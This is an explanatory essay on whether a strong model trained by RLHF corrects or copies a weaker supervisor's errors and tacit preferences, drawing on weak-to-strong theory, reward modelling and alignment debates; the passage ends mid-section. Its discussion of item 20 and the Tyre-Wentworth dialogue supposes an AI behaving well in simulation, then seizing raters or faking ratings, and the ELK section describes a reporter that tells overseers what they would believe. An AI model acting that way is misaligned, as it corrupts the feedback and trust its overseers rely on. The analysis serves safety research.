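# Can a stronger model recover preferences its weaker supervisor holds but cannot articulate?

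## Two ways a label can be wrong, and what recovering a preference means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A person marks the better of two answers from a model, and training moves the model toward the kind of answer people mark. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the method's rise to the fact that people often cannot express what they want from a system. The weak supervisor is the person whose labels train a more capable model, called the strong student. Experimenters often use a smaller model as the supervisor instead. A student that knows more than its supervisor may be able to tell that a label is wrong, but it receives only the labels and not the values behind them, and the labels contain more than one kind of mistake.

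Suppose a supervisor at an online shop compares pairs of replies to customers. The shop refunds purchases for 30 days, but the supervisor believes the limit is 14, so they label a reply that quotes 14 days as better than one that quotes 30. This is a factual error, which means a label that is wrong because the supervisor holds a false belief, and that they would change if they learned the truth.

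The same supervisor prefers warm replies in the morning and brisk ones late in the day, but would reject one set of labels if they saw both side by side. The rejected labels are value inconsistencies, meaning that they depart from the supervisor's own values even though the supervisor was not mistaken about any relevant fact.

At every hour, though, they favour replies that strike them as considerate, even though they cannot give a rule for what makes a reply considerate. These labels are correct, and they express a tacit preference, which is one that guides a person's choices although the person cannot state it as a rule.

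### The label as a sum

A short formula keeps these cases apart:

label = sign of [ v(x, b) + d(x) + e ]

Here x is the pair of replies and the setting in which the supervisor sees them, such as the time of day and which reply is on the left. v(x, b) is how much better the first reply is than the second by the supervisor's own values, given their beliefs b. d(x) is a systematic distortion, and e is random error. The supervisor chooses the first reply if v(x, b) + d(x) + e is positive.

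Suppose the two replies differ only in that the first quotes 14 days and the second quotes 30. With the false belief v might be +2, and with the true one −2. The supervisor's values are sound and only the false belief reverses the label, so the factual error belongs in b. The switch between preferring warm and brisk replies depends on the time of day, so it belongs in d. If the supervisor wavered between warm and brisk with no pattern, the inconsistency would belong in e. The preference for considerate replies is part of v, so a student that discarded every label the supervisor could not justify would discard part of what it should learn.

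| What the supervisor does | Where it sits | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the false refund rule | b | Supplying the fact |
| Prefers warm replies early, brisk ones late | d | Repeating the pair at both hours, then asking the supervisor to reconsider |
| Favours a phrasing or a position on the screen | d | Rewording the replies or swapping their order |
| Slips or wavers without a pattern | e | Repeating the pair under the same conditions |
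| Favours considerate replies | v | Nothing: the label survives all these checks |

Repeating or rewording items reveals a good deal of inconsistency in real human ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two sets of ratings for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. On pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, though there were only three such pairs.

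Neither check catches the refund error, because a false belief can produce perfectly consistent labels. The supervisor will mark 14 days as correct every time, whatever the wording or hour, until they learn the correct figure. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people about the capabilities of the AI agent they were judging changed both their beliefs and the preferences they gave. But a person's values can still be recovered despite a false belief. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models two people in a small artificial world who want a robot to reach the same goal, one of whom thinks the robot can pass through walls. They choose differently, but the learning method recovers the same goal from both sets of choices because, unlike an ordinary reward model, it represents what a person wants separately from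 what they expect to happen next.

The difference between d and e matters as much as the difference between facts and values. No feature of the item or the setting predicts a random error, and such errors tend to cancel over many labels. Some feature does predict a systematic error, so a model can learn it, and learns it more thoroughly with more labels. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows what happens when a method confuses the two. The paper simulates an agent that gives in to temptations that are close at hand. On three outings, the agent eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that allows only for random errors infers that the agent prefers donuts, while a model that also allows for temptation assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café.

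Real inconsistency can also be biased in one direction. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Raters who score nearly every prompt close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, which may explain some of the gap.

Asking the supervisor to reconsider applies a different standard from consistency. A reflective preference is what a person would choose after being informed, seeing their own inconsistencies and having time to think again. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still miss what they value. In the formula, the reflective preference is the sign of v(x, b) with true beliefs in place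 of b and with d and e removed. This assumes that thinking again removes the distortion and leaves v unchanged, but it might instead produce a new opinion. The supervisor might also decide that late customers do deserve brisk replies, in which case the switch was always part of v.

### Preferences people hold but cannot state

The standard evidence that people misread the causes of their own choices is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but explained that Tide was the best-known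 brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices from general theories about what usually causes such choices, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

The stocking result concerns a distortion, since position belongs in d, so it bears only indirectly on tacit preference. If a cause of choice can escape the chooser's notice, a value can also guide choices unnoticed. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not show people could never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical critique from 2025, objects that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, not introspection of the act of deciding. The objection changes little for labeling, because a usable rule for considerate replies would have to name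 the features that cause the supervisor's choice.

More recent measurements found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the stated weights correlated with the weights that best fitted the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse, so the choosers knew something about their own weights that observers did not infer from the choices alone. Individual choosers' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

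But the researchers had supplied the list of attributes, so a person could say that size mattered more than traffic without first having to discover that size mattered. For a quality like considerateness, the hard part is discovering which attributes matter.

A trainer also can't simply trust the reasons people give for their preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI replies and, on some trials, secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many wrote a justification for the wrong reply. The page showed only one reply, so weak memory for unfamiliar text may partly explain this. Some justifications still drew on the reply the participant had actually chosen, so the original judgment may have survived even though the participant missed the swap.

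### From comparisons to a reward model

Training on comparisons is well suited to tacit preferences because people don't have to explain their choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for.

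With language models the recipe, in Lambert's account, has three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high reward. A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

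P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is small when the model gave the label a high probability and large when it gave the label a low one. When one option leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the label favors that option and about 2.13 if it favors the other.

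In the label formula, if e follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavy tails, the chance that the supervisor marks reply A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability with r(A) − r(B) equal to v(x, b) + d(x). Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because raters still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Given enough labels, such a model can average out e, but nothing in the fitting separates v from d or replaces a false belief with a true one. The 14-day rule gets a high score because the supervisor rewards it.

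How much a distortion affects the scores also depends on the reward model's input, which usually includes the text but not the hour. Suppose the supervisor's values favour the warm reply by 0.5, the morning adds 1.5 and the late shift subtracts 1.5. The warm reply then wins 88% of the time early and 27% of the time late. If the labels are split evenly between the two shifts, it wins 57% overall, and the reward model learns a weak preference for warm replies, consistent with the supervisor's values. If three quarters of the labels come from the late shift, the figure drops to 42% and the model learns to prefer brisk replies. If complaints about late deliveries arrive mostly in the evening, the topic is a clue to the hour, and the model could learn to switch between warm and brisk replies as the supervisor does.

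### What counts as recovery

Most experiments measure how much a student improves on its supervisor with the performance gap recovered (PGR). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced PGR for a set-up in which a small model, the supervisor, labels examples and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels and sets a ceiling. PGR is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling model's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches the supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and any result above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalization.

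You can't always tell from a single PGR figure which mistakes the student corrected. In the shop, a student with a PGR of 0.5 might have read the real refund policy and corrected the labels about refunds, but kept every label that the late shift distorted.

PGR also depends on the gold label, the label an experiment treats as correct when it scores the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after seven days, and that a team of AI agents then reached 0.97. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took the gold labels for that test from public preference datasets and used a small language model as the supervisor. The score therefore measures agreement with the judgments in those datasets and does not show that a student learned what one particular supervisor values.

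A student could learn to match at least three things, which are the supervisor's labels, the supervisor's reflective preference, and the majority view of other people. Suppose the supervisor, comparing a warm reply with a brisk one late in the day, picks the brisk one, but on reflection might prefer the warm one, as might most other people. Now suppose the supervisor dislikes replies that use a customer's first name and would still dislike them after any amount of thought, but most people don't mind them. A student that has learned the majority view would appear to correct an error in the first case, but in the second it would override a value the supervisor really holds. Reward models are usually trained toward the majority label, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

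Even with the target fixed, "recovery" can mean two things. A student may represent the supervisor's values well enough to predict which labels the supervisor would take back on reflection, or its outputs may follow those values. Either can happen without the other. A student could represent the values accurately and still write brisk evening replies because training rewarded it for matching the labels. Another could write considerate replies because it learned from human text that people like them, without representing anything about this supervisor's values.

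Researchers give four answers. One is that the student corrects its supervisor's errors, because it has already learned the relevant facts and values and needs the labels only to identify the task. A second is that the student copies the errors, because training rewards it for predicting the labels, and the best prediction includes the supervisor's false beliefs and distortions. A third is that the labels cannot separate the supervisor's values from its errors, because different combinations of values, beliefs and mistakes produce the same choices. The last is that sometimes there is no preference to recover, because the supervisor had no opinion (a non-attitude) or formed one while answering, influenced by how the question was asked (a constructed preference).

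## The case that a strong student corrects its supervisor's errors

A strong student might recover preferences its supervisor can't articulate because of what it learned before it saw any labels. A large language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that after this stage a strong model should already represent the tasks a supervisor cares about. For example, if it can write complicated code, it should also be able to tell whether that code does what the user asked for. The labels would then only have to indicate which task the supervisor means, rather than teach the task.

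Suppose the student in the shop example has read the published policies. The supervisor labels 200 pairs of replies about policy and picks the accurate reply in 180 of them. The other 20 pairs are about refunds, and in those the supervisor picks the reply that wrongly quotes 14 days. The rule "prefer the accurate reply" fits 90% of the labels, and the student already has the concept of an accurate reply. If the student learns that rule, it will prefer the reply that correctly quotes 30 days.

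The argument is even more attractive for tacit preferences. The supervisor can't say what makes a reply considerate, but the student has read many letters, apologies and complaints, so a few hundred labels might be enough for it to identify the concept the supervisor is applying. Burns and colleagues expect this to work best when the concept is salient, meaning easy to draw out of the model's internal representations. Students in their experiments usually beat their supervisors, though the results for chat preferences were among the weakest.

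### Grasping values and acting on them

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) made a related case about human values in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned about advanced AI, expected the complexity of human values to make it hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes the way people would. Barnett replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already close to an average person at telling good outcomes from bad ones, and that developers could use its answers as the function because it gave them openly when asked. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those outcomes.

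In a comment on the post, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that predicting human approval had never been the hard part, since a superintelligent system could obviously do it. He argued that the hard part is getting values into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of values matters because it means more has to go in correctly. Barnett thought this missed the point, because the post had never said that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people.

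Barnett's observation supports the premise that a student already has the concept before it is trained on labels, but it doesn't show that training will connect the student's behaviour to that concept. Another commenter on Barnett's post argued that better understanding may not help, because a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the unwanted ones. The outcome then depends on how easy the intended goal is to specify compared with its rivals. For example, a student that can represent "considerate" can probably also represent "what this supervisor marks at the end of a shift".

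Barnett's standard was also the judgment of ordinary people, which is a good guide to the refund policy but not to this supervisor's dislike of first names.

### Averaging over similar items

A student can also correct errors by pooling labels. Suppose each label on a certain kind of item is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the student gives all items of that kind the answer that most of the labels support. With five labels, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

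10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

With 25 labels, the figure rises to 98%. The student is then far more accurate than any single label, although it has seen only those labels.

This only works if the labels are right more than half the time. Suppose each label comes from one of two shifts, picked at random, and the student can't tell which. The warm reply, which fits the supervisor's own values, is preferred in more than half the labels if both shifts are equally likely, but in less than half if three quarters of the labels come from the late shift.

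| Kind of item | Each label right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Warm against brisk, shifts equal | 57% | 63% | 76% |
| Warm against brisk, mostly late shift | 42% | 35% | 21% |
| Refund period | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging doesn't remove the refund error, because every label on that kind of item is wrong, and more labels only make the wrong answer look more certain. It reliably removes only one kind of value inconsistency, random wavering. Burns and colleagues saw the same contrast when they created synthetic labels with different kinds of errors. Students overcame random errors but tended to keep errors that were easy to predict.

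The result also depends on which items the student treats as the same kind. If it groups refund questions with all the other policy questions, nine in ten labels in the group favour the accurate reply, so the majority label is correct for refunds too.

### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a theory on this idea of similarity. In their example, the weak supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student could improve on the rule by correctly labeling reviews that the rule got wrong, which they call pseudolabel correction. It could also label the reviews that the rule skipped, which they call coverage expansion.

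Most of the negative reviews that the rule labeled have the correct label, but one that complains of "an incredible waste of two hours" has the wrong one. Each review is linked to its neighbours, which here are its paraphrases. One paraphrase of the mislabeled review complains of "a horrible waste of two hours" and has the correct label. If the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't copy the mistake on the first review without also disagreeing with the correct label on the second. As long as most labels are correct and enough of these links exist, the student fits the labels best by disagreeing with the wrong ones.

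The expansion condition specifies how many links are enough. For any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled reviews that the student could get right, the set's neighbours must include a share of the mislabeled reviews more than c times the set's share of the correctly labeled ones. If c is 0.8 and the set holds half of the correctly labeled reviews, its neighbours must include more than 40% of the mislabeled ones.

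For a student that treats neighbours alike, the theory then gives a limit on its true error within each class:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, and D is the share the student disagrees with. The result requires α to be below one half and the student to fit the labels reasonably well. With no expansion (c = 0), the limit is D + α, which holds for any student and does not guarantee improvement. The full version adds a term for items where the student's answers differ between neighbours.

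Lang and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, they estimated c at 0.85, and D was 12%. The formula gives an error limit of 9%, a tighter version gives 5%, and the student's error was 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, c was only 0.50, and D was 29%. The limit was 37%, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, at 35%. So the theory distinguished the class where the student corrected the rule's errors from the class where it didn't, though this is one small test and they estimated c with a heuristic. On unlabeled reviews, the student's error was 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. This coverage expansion relies on similar links, but between unlabeled and labeled reviews.

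A student can correct its supervisor's errors only if its representation keeps it from fitting those errors without making others. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

The refund error fails this requirement if only paraphrases count as neighbours. Every paraphrase of a reply that quotes 30 days also quotes 30 days, so the supervisor rejects them all, and no correct label is close enough to help. The student can correct the error only if it uses a broader kind of similarity, such as "states the shop's real policy", which links refund replies to correctly labeled replies about delivery or exchanges. A strong model that has read the policies might do this.

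The condition is easier to meet for value inconsistency. When the hour is hidden, a pair of replies labeled late in the day has an almost exact neighbour labeled in the morning, so many wrong labels are linked to correct ones. These links disappear if the topic reveals the hour, because a complaint about a late delivery then has other evening complaints as its neighbours. The same mechanism can also erase a real preference. A reply with the customer's first name is a close neighbour of the same reply without it, and a student that treats the two alike will discard the supervisor's dislike of first names as an error.

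### Disagreement as a measure of gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result about how much the student improves. Suppose the supervisor gives scores instead of choices, and measure error as the average squared difference from the true scores. Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's. The more the trained student still disagrees with its supervisor, the more it has gained.

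The proof is geometric. It treats each way of scoring the items as a point, with points closer together the more their scores agree. The scorings that the student can learn form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the true scores lie in the region and that the region is convex, which means that a blend of any two scorings in it is also in it. Under these assumptions, the line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving toward the truth, but it is already at the nearest point. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

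In the shop example, the warm reply deserves a score of +0.5 by the supervisor's values, but the supervisor gives it +2 in the morning and −1 late in the day. For the policy questions, suppose the accurate reply always deserves +2, and the supervisor gives it +2 on nine topics out of ten but −2 on refunds.

| Labels | What the student can represent | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
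|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply, shifts equal | One score for all hours | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Warm reply, three quarters late | One score for all hours | 2.25 | 1.69 | 0.56 |
| Warm reply, either mix | A score for each shift | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Policy questions | One score for accuracy | 1.6 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Policy questions | A separate score for refunds | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The student improves on its supervisor only where it cannot represent the supervisor's error. A student with a single accuracy score settles on +1.6 for every topic and so gets refunds right, but if it has a separate score for refunds, it copies the false belief exactly. The same is true of the distortion by hour, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the student to correct one kind of error more than the other.

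A smaller squared error also doesn't guarantee the right choice. When three quarters of the labels come from the late shift, the student removes three quarters of the supervisor's error, but its score for the warm reply is −0.25, so it still picks the brisk one.

For factual errors, it is fairly safe to assume that the student can represent the truth, provided it has learned the relevant fact. For values, the student must be able to represent this particular supervisor's idea of considerateness, and pretraining mostly teaches it other people's. Charikar and colleagues allow for a student that can only approximate the truth by adding an error term that grows as the approximation gets worse. The convexity assumption holds when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network, but usually fails when it adjusts the whole network.

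Supervisors in preference training make choices rather than give scores. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, with two changes. First, the student blends the outputs of many small classifiers, which restores convexity up to an error that shrinks as the number of classifiers grows. Second, training reverses the order of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, which depends on which set comes first. Ordinary training puts the supervisor's probabilities first, but this result needs the student's first. Their experiments matched the prediction well with 100 classifiers, but the guarantee doesn't cover a reward model trained in the ordinary way.

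### When the gain disappears

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has identified limits of the effect in simplified models. In one of the more favourable results, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that in some networks the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement was smaller or vanished.

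More labels can also eliminate the student's gain over its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) found that a linear student with the same capacity as its teacher could beat it only if the number of labels fell within certain limits. With too few labels, the student lacked enough signal, and with too many, it in many cases learned the teacher's noise. Under some conditions, the upper limit did not apply to a student with more features than its teacher. The paper also cites a study of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in language models, where adding teacher labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

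This differs from the averaging calculation, in which more labels always helped, because the teacher here is a model that has finished training. Noise in its training caused mistakes that it now repeats whenever it labels the same item. A person with a false belief or a settled habit also repeats the same mistakes, so extra labels from that person can hurt. Extra labels do help when a person wavers at random.

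Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors misled by features that usually accompany the right answer in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* Photographs usually show cows on pasture and camels in desert, so a model that has seen few cows in deserts may misjudge them. In the theory, a student given enough labels always improves on its supervisor if such unusual cases are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. As the two shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink roughly with the square of the difference. If the shares are 40% and 10% and the usual and unusual cases look different enough, the gain can vanish however many labels the student gets.

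Experiments on four image datasets were consistent with this, including the awkward consequence that giving the student more balanced images reduced its gain when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

The supervisors in this theory err because they learned from too few examples of the unusual cases. That reasonably describes a new employee who has handled few refunds and guesses the rule, so the theory's conditions could hold for some factual errors. The theory fits the late-shift habit poorly, because the supervisor's preference for brisk replies at that hour doesn't come from a shortage of examples. Nothing in the theory implies that matching the two sets of data would remove that preference.

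Even a trainer who knows how accurate the supervisor is can't tell whether the student will improve. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but one leaves the student with an error of 3 and the other with an error of 6. The outcome depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. For a student that learns the closest scoring it can represent, in a linear model, the gain is exactly

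gain = supervisor's error that the student can't represent − true scores that the student can't represent

with both parts measured as average squares. If the student can't represent the late-shift habit, it gains. If it can't represent the supervisor's dislike of first names, it loses. Both appear to the trainer as disagreement between the student and the labels.

Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisor labels and trained student, but different true scores. The student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one case and 1 higher in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can show which case applies, so the trainer needs some labels that are known to be right. The trainer can produce these for refunds by looking up the policy, but for warm and brisk replies the supervisor would have to provide them after seeing the morning and evening labels side by side.

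## The case that a strong student learns the labeler, errors included

In the results so far, a student improves on its supervisor only where it can't represent the supervisor's mistakes. A more capable student can represent more kinds of mistakes, so it could copy more of its supervisor's.

Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky describes the errors people make when rating AI outputs as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, so a model that learns the ratings accurately learns a distorted description of what the raters want.

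The refund error shows why compactness matters. One short sentence describes it: this supervisor thinks the limit is 14 days. Training on the labels rewards the student for learning this, because it can then predict every refund label, whereas applying the real policy would get them all wrong. A rater's weakness for flattery or long answers is almost as short to describe, and so is the late-shift habit if the student can see or infer the hour, but random slips have no short description.

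Item 20 also claims that an AI which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people who give them. A student can copy errors without being nearly that dangerous, so evidence that it copies them does not yet support this further claim.

### The strawberry and the button

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an earlier example, in which an AI has to learn what it means for a strawberry to be on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's camera, and a second person presses a button when they see a strawberry. The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but "whatever makes this person think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed" also fit the labels.

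The rival concepts may even fit the labels better. If a plastic strawberry fools the second person, a model of strawberries mispredicts the label, while a model of the person's judgment gets it right. If the person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, only a model of the button can account for the label, by learning that presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor. Experiments don't help either, because an AI that tests the rival concepts by pressing the button itself will find that the press counts as a strawberry. Yudkowsky added that the problem might appear late, because an AI may understand strawberries long before it understands the people who label them.

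The example fits factual errors better than value inconsistencies. The strawberry and the refund policy exist independently of the labeler, so a trainer could try to make the student model the world instead of the labeler, which is one of the remedies Yudkowsky considered. But this supervisor's idea of considerateness exists only in the supervisor's judgment, so the student has to model the supervisor to learn it, and then separate the supervisor's values from the supervisor's habits.

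### Why a small average error can matter

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a written dialogue debating item 20. Eli Tyre asked why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would cause a catastrophe rather than a modest loss. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the word "bias" suggests the data is nearly right, whereas in many situations human ratings are very far from what people want. An approximation is safe only if it is roughly correct everywhere.

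This matters because developers use reward models to search for high-scoring outputs. Suppose a reward model is off by 0.1 on 99% of replies, but scores the other 1% five points too high because they contain an invented policy, stated confidently, that the supervisor can't check. The average error is only 0.15. If a language model writes 100 replies and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one comes from the bad 1%, and its five extra points will usually make it the winner. With 500 replies, the chance is over 99%. The misfit theorem in the previous section limits an average error, so it offers little protection here.

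Ratings can also go wrong when nobody is mistaken about a fact. In one of Wentworth's examples, queues take up 95% of a theme park visit but only about 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given that evening would differ from one given in the queue.

A commenter on the dialogue partly defended imperfect scores. If a score is the true value plus an independent error, and extremely high true values are common enough relative to extremely large errors, then selecting more strongly for high scores keeps raising the true value. The commenter conceded that independence is a very strong assumption. The assumption fails for the invented policies, where the same feature makes the reply worse and raises its score.

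Wentworth's larger worry was about what the AI would pursue. Wentworth expects a capable AI to form a concept of human happiness much like people's own, even without labels. But training on ratings would lead the AI to pursue its concept of the rating process, because pursuing ratings earns more reward wherever happiness and ratings differ during training. After deployment, such an AI might stage the scenes a rater would see, force the real raters to press thumbs-up, or fill the database with good ratings.

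Tyre objected that trainers would penalise such behaviour in simulations. Wentworth replied that an AI that accurately models its training could behave well in a simulation because the real raters outside the simulation would penalise bad behaviour, and then seize control of those raters once it could reach them. The AI would not need a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

Tyre then noticed that a good outcome depended on the AI generalising by just the right amount. If it is penalised for stabbing and shooting people, it has to learn something as broad as "don't violate people's bodies", or it will treat a new weapon as allowed. But it must not generalise so far that it learns the explanation that covers every example, which is that the raters disliked them. Tyre found the argument plausible but wasn't fully convinced, partly because GPT-4 looked more like a set of overlapping rules of thumb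 than a system searching for ways to reach a goal. Wentworth also pointed out that item 20 alone doesn't rule out success from training on labeled examples of happy people. Its conclusion that the outcome is lethal applies only if the AI ends up optimising hard for the labels.

### The human simulator

Tyre asked whether raters who knew everything would solve the problem. Wentworth said they roughly would, except that ratings and truth would then agree on every training example, so the examples couldn't determine whether the AI learned to pursue ratings or truth.

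Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed a similar tie in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to judge with confidence.

Two kinds of reporter fit those labels equally well. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. They agree on every simple scene, but if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that nothing is wrong. In the shop, the two would agree about delivery times, but the simulator would give the refund period as 14 days.

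If the labels are perfect, training will tend to produce whichever reporter is easier to find. That could still be the simulator, because as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed, translating it into human terms may become more complicated faster than imitating human reasoning does. Any systematic error in the labels gives the simulator a further advantage, because only the simulator can reproduce it.

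### How few labels it takes

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the odds between two hypotheses given new evidence, shows how quickly an ideal learner would pick up such an error. Suppose 5% of the shop's pairs are about refunds, and the student considers two hypotheses. Under A, the supervisor prefers accurate replies but gets 10% of labels wrong at random. Under B, the supervisor has the same preference and random error rate but believes the refund limit is 14 days.

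When the supervisor picks the 14-day reply, B gave that label a probability of 0.9. A gave it only 0.1, because A can explain it only as a slip. Each such label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by nine. The hypotheses make the same predictions about all other pairs, so those labels change nothing. If the student starts out thinking A is a million times more likely, then after k of these labels

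odds of B against A = 9ᵏ / 1,000,000

Six labels on refund pairs multiply the odds in favor of B by 9⁶, or 531,441, which still leaves A more likely. The seventh makes B nearly five times more likely than A. Since one pair in every 20 is a refund pair, getting seven takes about 140 labels in total. If the supervisor sometimes slips on refund pairs too, as B allows, each slip cancels the evidence from one other refund label, and the expected total is closer to 175.

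| Starting odds in favour of A | 14-day labels needed | Total labels if 5% are about refunds | Total labels if 0.1% are about refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand to one | 4 | 80 | 4,000 |
| A million to one | 7 | 140 | 7,000 |
| A billion to one | 10 | 200 | 10,000 |
| A trillion to one | 13 | 260 | 13,000 |

Strong initial doubt about B delays the copying very little. An error's rarity delays it much more, so a student may never learn an error that affects one item in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the student can represent B. If it can't, it won't learn B from any number of labels, and the theories of correction rely on this case. Neural networks don't calculate these odds explicitly, so the figures describe an ideal learner and not any particular model.

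The student also needs seven labels if the quirk is a value, such as the supervisor's dislike of first names, rather than a false belief. A student that was slow to learn every quirk would also be slow to learn what is unusual about this supervisor's values.

### A growing gap

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 blog post by Abram Demski that shares its title with the paper by Burns and colleagues, argues that correction must eventually fail as the student gets stronger. Demski first explains why students don't always copy their labels. Suppose a weak model thinks a coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. If experimenters sample each flip from the model separately, the labels are a mixture of heads and tails. A student that can represent both hypotheses and several others, but not a fair coin, couldn't imitate those labels.

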